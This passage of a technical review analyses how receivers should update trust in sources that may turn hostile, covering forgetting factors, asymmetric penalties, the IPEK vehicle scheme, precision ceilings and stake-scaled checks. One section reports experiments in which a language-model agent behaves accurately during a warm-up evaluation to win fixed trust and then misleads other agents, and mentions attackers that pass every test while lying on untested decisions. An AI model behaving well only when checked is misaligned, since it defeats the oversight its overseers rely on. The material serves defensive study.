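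This result is compatible with the earlier finding that a shrinking learning rate leaves a receiver slow to detect a defection, because this forecaster always has an honest expert whose accuracy never changes and needs only to find out which of the two is better. A receiver with a single source has no other expert to rely on. Like Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee, the result applies only when each round's loss is at most 1, so it doesn't cover a single lie at an enormous stake.

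### Modelling the source's motives

The main reply to the argument is that a receiver can form beliefs about what the source wants. *A Formal Model of Interpersonal Inference* (Moutoussis et al., 2014) extended active inference by giving an agent beliefs about its partner's preferences. A receiver with such beliefs about its sources could predict when a hostile one would gain by lying, and would no longer have to treat defection as random.

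Suppose honest sources are right 95% of the time, and every tenth report has a stake of 20 while the rest have a stake of 1. One source in a hundred is an enemy that behaves like an honest source when the stake is low and lies whenever it is high. A receiver with a constant hazard rate of 1% would believe nearly all of the enemy's first ten lies over its own 4-to-1 sensor, because the low-stake reports between them keep restoring its trust. Its total loss would be close to 200.

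A receiver with the correct model of the enemy also believes the first lie. But the lie raises the probability that the source is an enemy from 1% to 17%, and low-stake reports don't lower it again, since an enemy would send them too. The receiver has now lost 20 and gives the next high-stake report a 79% chance of being accurate, which is just too low to outweigh the sensor.

This protection depends on the receiver modelling the enemy correctly. Since the modelled enemy always lies at a stake of 20, a single accurate report at that stake convinces the receiver that the source is honest. An enemy waiting for a stake of 1,000 could send that report and gain complete trust. The receiver would then be more exposed than one that assumes a constant hazard rate, because that receiver never becomes certain the source is honest.

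To guard against this, the receiver has to consider many possible enemies. Ten possible target stakes and ten possible time horizons already give a hundred kinds of enemy, and the receiver must work out how each would behave. That behaviour depends on how much the enemy thinks the receiver trusts it, which depends on what the receiver thinks the enemy will do. Salonen and Wiberg describe this as an infinite regress of expectations. Game theorists usually avoid it with John Harsanyi's method, which replaces the regress with a single probability distribution over the players' possible types. However, a real attacker may not share the distribution that the receiver's designer chose.

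Judging motives can also make honest sources less useful. Morris models an adviser who may share the decision maker's aims or may always push for a higher decision. The bad adviser tends to answer 1, so answering 1 lowers any adviser's reputation, even if the answer turns out to be correct. A good adviser who wants people to listen to her later therefore has a reason to answer 0 when her evidence favours 1. If she cares enough about her future influence, her advice conveys no information.

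If the receiver in the warehouse suspects that some sources want to lure it to the right-hand bay, an honest source that cares about its future influence may avoid reporting crates there. Morris weighs this loss of information against two benefits. Concern for reputation makes bad advisers less biased, and the decision maker learns something about which kind of adviser it has. Any of the three effects can be the largest. A source that simply reports its best estimate wouldn't cause the loss, which arises only when sources care about their future influence.

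Even with a perfect model of motives, the receiver can't distinguish a friend from an enemy that sends the same reports until the last one. It can still use its initial belief about the source to decide how much to risk. If one source in a hundred is an enemy, and acting on an accurate report saves the robot a minute, the robot should act on a report only if a false one would delay it by less than 99 minutes, however many accurate reports the source has already sent.

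## Update rules designed to resist betrayal

A receiver that can't model its sources' motives can still change how it weights them based on their records. It can gradually give old reports less weight, penalise a lie more heavily than it rewards an accurate report, or keep testing sources after a trial period. It can also limit how far any source may move its beliefs, however good that source's record.

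### Letting old reports fade

Jøsang and Ismail propose giving old feedback less weight, which takes a small change to Beta counting. Before adding each new report, the receiver multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.9, a report counts as 1 when it arrives, 0.9 after one more report and 0.81 after two. These weights never add up to more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the receiver holds at most ten reports' worth of evidence.

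A long accurate record then gives an expected accuracy of 11/12, or 0.92. If the source lies n times in a row, this falls to

(10 × 0.9ⁿ + 1) / 12

which drops below one half at the seventh lie, however many accurate reports came before. If the receiver's own sensor favours the correct bay by 4 to 1, only the first two lies outweigh it. Without forgetting, a source with fifty accurate reports could outweigh the sensor twelve times.

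Trust recovers just as quickly. A source that the receiver completely distrusts needs seven accurate reports to bring its trust back to one half, and nineteen to outweigh the sensor again. Without forgetting, a source that had sent fifty accurate reports and then fifty lies would need 154 more accurate reports to outweigh the sensor again.

This invites on-off attacks. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a source can repeat a cycle of five accurate reports and one lie indefinitely, and every lie will get more weight than the sensor. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with devices that send data to a central hub. An attacker leaves the data alone for 100 time slots, tampers with it for 50, and repeats. An average that weights all slots equally still doesn't reveal the attack by the end of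 the first burst of tampering. An average that favours recent slots falls quickly but recovers as soon as the tampering stops.

Forgetting also discards useful evidence about honest sources. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the receiver never gives a report odds better than 11 to 1, even if the source is right 99% of the time. A receiver whose own sensor gave odds of 12 to 1 would overrule that source whenever the two disagreed. A factor of 0.98 raises the limit to 51 to 1, but the source can then lie 35 times before its expected accuracy falls below one half.

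### Penalties larger than rewards

A designer can slow an attacker's recovery of trust by making trust fall faster than it rises. Kang and Wu (2014), in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, apply this idea to networks in which viewers' computers pass small chunks of video to one another and attackers send corrupted chunks. They call a rule resistant to on-off attacks if a run of corrupted chunks lowers trust by more than an equally long run of clean chunks would raise it.

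This condition is weaker than it looks, because Beta counting already meets it whenever the expected accuracy is above one half. But Kang and Wu point out that a peer can keep its Beta score above one half forever while sending one corrupted chunk after every two clean ones.

Their own rule does better because clean chunks can't make up for corrupted ones. For a peer that has sent c clean chunks and d corrupted ones,

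trust = e^(−ρd) × c / (c + η)

In the simulations, η is 1 and ρ is ln 2, so each corrupted chunk halves the highest trust a peer can reach. Trust in a peer that corrupted half its chunks fell below 0.1 within ten interactions. When trust was measured as the peer's share of clean chunks instead, it stayed at or above 0.5.

Kang and Wu offer a proof that the rule is resistant whenever ρ is greater than ln(1 + 1/η), but this claim fails for new peers when η is large. With η at 10 and ρ at 0.1, a peer that has sent one clean chunk gains about nine times as much from a second clean chunk as it loses from a corrupted one. At the simulated settings, the rule is resistant once a peer has sent one clean chunk.

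The more serious problem is that the rule punishes honest peers. A congested network can damage a chunk, and the receiver can't tell this from sabotage. An honest peer with one damaged chunk in twenty would have a trust of only 0.03 after a hundred chunks. Kang and Wu therefore let both counts fade, the corrupted count more slowly than the clean one. If the corrupted count shrinks by a tenth with each new chunk, one error still halves a peer's trust, and any peer, honest or not, can reduce that loss from a half to a tenth by sending eighteen clean chunks.

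Kang and Wu also replace the usual single cut-off with two. A receiver deals freely with peers whose trust is at least 0.9, refuses those below 0.5, and deals with the rest half the time. In a simulated network where a fifth of the peers were malicious, the two cut-offs gave higher data rates than a single cut-off of 0.8, and the advantage grew as network conditions worsened. However, with η at 1 and ρ at ln 2, one fresh error takes a peer's directly earned trust below 0.5. An honest peer then gets a second chance only as the error fades or if other peers recommend it.

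Salimitari and colleagues build the asymmetry into a moving average of each source's scores. The receiver gives a new score a very large weight when a source with a good average does something bad, and a very small weight when a source with a bad average does something good. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, zero separates good from bad, and the two weights are 0.9 and 0.05. One score of −0.8 then lowers a source's average from 0.8 to −0.64. The source needs twelve scores of 0.8 to bring its average back above zero, whether the bad score came from an attack or a faulty reading.

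### Heavier penalties for critical events

A fixed penalty still lets a source rebuild its record on trivial reports and spend it on important ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, addresses this for vehicles that warn each other about potholes, accidents and road closures. When a vehicle sees an event for itself, it compares other vehicles' reports with what it saw. The system, also called IPEK, rates the severity of each event, S, and how critical its location is, L, from 0 to 1. An accurate report closes a fraction α of the gap between the sender's trust and 1. A false report removes a fraction β of its trust. When both vehicles have a clear view,

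α = 0.15 × (0.6S + 0.4L)  
β = 5 × α × (S + L − SL)

For a routine event, with both ratings at 0.2, α is 3% and β is 5.4%. For a critical event, with both at 0.9, α is 13.5% and β is 67%. A lie about a critical event therefore lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.265. The source then needs 43 accurate reports about routine events, or nine about critical ones, to return to 0.8.

This makes repeated betrayals much harder. Suppose a source lies about a critical event after every nine accurate routine reports. If its trust is 0.8 just before the first lie, it falls to 0.44 before the second and 0.35 before the third, and eventually settles at about 0.32. With the constant rates that Abasıkeleş-Turgut uses for comparison, it would recover to about 0.78 before every later lie. Trust before the first lie is 0.8 under either version.

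Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested IPEK in a simulation of 150 vehicles. In the main test, a quarter of the vehicles were attackers that lied about severe events and gave false ratings of other vehicles. A central authority combined the ratings and excluded vehicles whose trust stayed low. IPEK could catch 80% of the attackers while wrongly excluding about 4% of honest vehicles, whereas Beta counting had to exclude about 26% of honest vehicles to catch as many. The Beta counter had no forgetting factor, so the test doesn't show whether IPEK would beat the simpler remedy of adding one. With cut-offs fixed in advance, IPEK took an average of 251 seconds to exclude an attacker, compared with 207 for Beta counting.

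Weighting updates by importance helps only if attackers choose their lies by importance. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut replaced this weighting with constant rates, IPEK became worse at catching attackers that lied about severe events, but slightly better at distinguishing honest vehicles from on-off attackers that ignored severity.

### What the penalties do to honest sources

IPEK underestimates honest sources that sometimes err, as does a receiver that copies the human asymmetry. If other vehicles judge a source's reports correct 95% of the time, the source's trust score drifts towards 0.91 for routine events and 0.79 for critical ones. IPEK reduces the penalty when either vehicle was far from the event and might have misread it, but this brought no consistent benefit in the simulations.

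A larger penalty also did not make IPEK's trust scores better at separating attackers from honest vehicles. IPEK's penalty formula multiplies the reward rate by 5. Raising this multiplier to 7 increased the share of attackers caught from 89.5% to 95%, but it also increased the share of honest vehicles wrongly excluded from 7.8% to 26.1%. The change lowered trust scores for all vehicles, so more of both kinds fell below the cut-off.

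Heavy penalties also let attackers harm honest sources by framing them. In the main IPEK test, attackers rated honest vehicles 0 and their accomplices 1 when a severe event gave them the chance. IPEK counters this by comparing each vehicle's ratings with the median rating from all witnesses and discounting vehicles that deviate from it across many targets. Without this step, even at its best cut-off, the system excluded 43% of honest vehicles and caught only 60% of attackers.

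Kang and Wu rely more on direct experience. In their simulations, after n interactions with a peer, a receiver gives its own experience a weight of n / (n + 1) and other peers' recommendations the rest. After fifty interactions, recommendations count for about 2%, so framing a peer with false recommendations has little effect on an established relationship. But a receiver that has never dealt with a peer has to judge it entirely by others' recommendations.

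### Trust that stays fixed after a trial period

Testing a new source once and then relying on the result can go wrong, as *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows, though it seems to take less work than monitoring the source forever. In the paper's experiments, small groups of language-model agents discussed multiple-choice questions over ten rounds, with one agent in each group arguing for a wrong answer. In one version, the system's owner first gave every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and set its trust score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got eight right received 0.64. The other agents saw this score beside its messages and were told to make trust their main consideration. The owner never changed the score afterwards.

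The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It covers only questions that every honest agent ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed trust, attacker wrong from the start | Fixed trust, attacker accurate in the warm-up | Continued updates, attacker accurate in the warm-up |
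|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start, but it was much worse than having no trust scores when the attacker behaved well during the warm-up. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 73%.

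In the last column, the owner also rescored agents on a random fifth of the later questions. This brought the average down to 22%, the same as without trust scores. Abedini and colleagues describe the updates as an effective countermeasure, and they undid most of the damage that fixed trust had caused. But only Ministral and Qwen3 were less vulnerable than without trust scores. For the other three models, this attacker still did better against continually updated trust scores than against none.

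Part of the remaining harm may come from the delay. If the owner rescores one question in five, the attacker's first rescoring comes, on average, at the fifth question after the warm-up. Abedini and colleagues used a learning rate of 40% before smoothing. If each rescoring removed that share of the trust placed in the attacker, trust would fall below half its starting level after about ten questions. Rescoring more often would shorten the delay, but the owner must already know the answer to every question it rescores.

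The attacker in this test knew when the warm-up took place, which Abedini and colleagues call a worst case. They also mention a more difficult attacker that cares only about particular decisions the test questions don't cover. It could stay trusted by answering every test question correctly, even if the owner never stopped testing.

### A ceiling on precision

All these rules react to a lie only after the receiver discovers it. To reduce the harm from the first lie, the receiver has to limit the influence of sources with perfect records. For continuous reports, it can cap the precision it assigns to any source, much as a hazard rate caps trust when there are only two bays.

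In the warehouse, the receiver's own estimate has a precision of 1, so its typical error without the source would be one metre. The source's reports have a precision of 9. The table shows how much a four-metre lie would mislead the receiver under different ceilings, and how accurate the receiver would be when the source is honest.

| Ceiling on the source's precision | Shift caused by a four-metre lie (m) | Typical error with an honest source (m) |
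|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

A ceiling of 3 reduces accuracy only slightly but gives little protection. Lowering it to 0.25 makes the lie nearly harmless but loses most of the benefit of listening to the source. A ceiling also limits only the fraction of the gap that the receiver crosses, so a forty-metre lie would still move its belief by thirty metres under a ceiling of 3. The receiver could refuse to move more than one metre on any single report, but it would then respond too little when an honest source reported that someone had moved the crate.

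An attacker with several identities can get around a ceiling that applies to each source separately. Ten sources with a precision of 1 each, reporting the same four-metre lie, would together shift the receiver's estimate by 3.6 metres.

Abedini and colleagues' mathematical model suggests how low a ceiling must be when agents repeatedly exchange opinions. Each agent's belief is a mixture of its starting belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. Let ψ be the pull of other agents compared with that of an agent's own starting belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a group of N agents who all hear each other, an attacker that never changes its mind determines more than half of the average final opinion if the others give it a weight above

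((N − 2) / N) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ)

With six agents and a ψ of 0.6, this limit is 0.44. With a ψ of 0.8, it falls to 0.17, less than the 0.2 each agent would give the attacker if it weighted its five peers equally. Easily influenced agents would therefore have to give every source less than an equal share and rely more on their own evidence. If the attacker is at the centre of a star-shaped network, no limit on its share helps, because the other agents receive reports from no one else.

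The model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the language-model agents' stated beliefs, but those agents did not use active inference. Neither did the simulated peers and vehicles of Kang and Wu and Abasıkeleş-Turgut. Shah and Pashea's active-inference agent comes closer because it combined a ceiling with forgetting, but it applied both to its policy precision rather than to the weight of reports. The effects of a ceiling on the precision of reports, as in the warehouse table, come from arithmetic alone.

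### Agreement among independent sources

A receiver can also require a second source to agree before it makes a large change to its belief. If one source in a hundred is an attacker and attackers act independently, both sources will be attackers in one case in 10,000. But if each honest source errs 5% of the time, two honest sources will disagree about the bay in 9.5% of cases, and the receiver will have to use its own sensor. If only one source has seen the crate, the receiver must either wait or ignore a report that is probably right.

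With three sources, the receiver can take the median of their reports. Two honest reports near 0 and a lie of 4 give a median near 0, whereas the average would be about 1.3. When all three sources are honest and equally precise, the median's typical error is about 16% larger than the average's. This small loss of accuracy protects against one liar, but two liars who agree can still control the median.

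In the IPEK simulations, this protection failed once attackers who colluded and gave false ratings made up about a third of all vehicles. With between 33% and 36% attackers, the system excluded more than half of the honest vehicles on average.

Attackers can be a majority of the witnesses to an event even when they are a minority of all vehicles. If a third of all vehicles are attackers and three vehicles picked at random witness an event, attackers will outnumber honest witnesses 26% of the time. If only a tenth are attackers, this happens 3% of the time. When attackers are the majority, the median matches their ratings, and IPEK starts to discount the honest witnesses.

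Agreement between sources also means little if one has repeated what it heard from another. Çatal and colleagues reduce this problem for active-inference agents by having them share likelihoods, but none of their agents lied.

### Checks that scale with the stakes

Checking a report before acting on it can protect the receiver from a first lie, which weighting a source's accuracy by stakes cannot do. Checking every report would make the source pointless, so the receiver has to choose which ones to check. Abedini and colleagues checked questions at random, which prevents an attacker from predicting the checks. But if an attacker lies only on rare, important questions and the receiver checks one question in five, four lies will pass on average before a check catches one.

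The receiver can instead check more often when the stakes are higher. Suppose that a lie always ends the source's credibility, either because a check catches it or because the receiver finds out later. If the attacker gains S from a successful lie and its credibility is worth V, lying doesn't pay as long as the probability of a check is at least

1 − V/S

If V is 5, the receiver doesn't need to check reports with a stake of 1, but it should check 75% of those with a stake of 20 and 99.5% of those with a stake of 1,000. If one report in ten has a stake of 20 and the rest have a stake of 1, the receiver makes an average of 7.5 checks per hundred reports. If it checked all reports at the same rate, it would need 75 checks per hundred to deter the same attacker.

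The receiver loses most of the value of an honest source's high-stakes reports by checking them, because a robot that drives to a bay to check a report gains little from having received it. The receiver also has to estimate the stake and what credibility is worth to the attacker. IPEK scales its penalties with the importance of an event, but not its checks, so its results don't show how well scaling the checks would work. The calculation also assumes that the attacker values its future credibility. An attacker that plans to leave after one successful lie has a V of zero, and only a check on every report would deter it.
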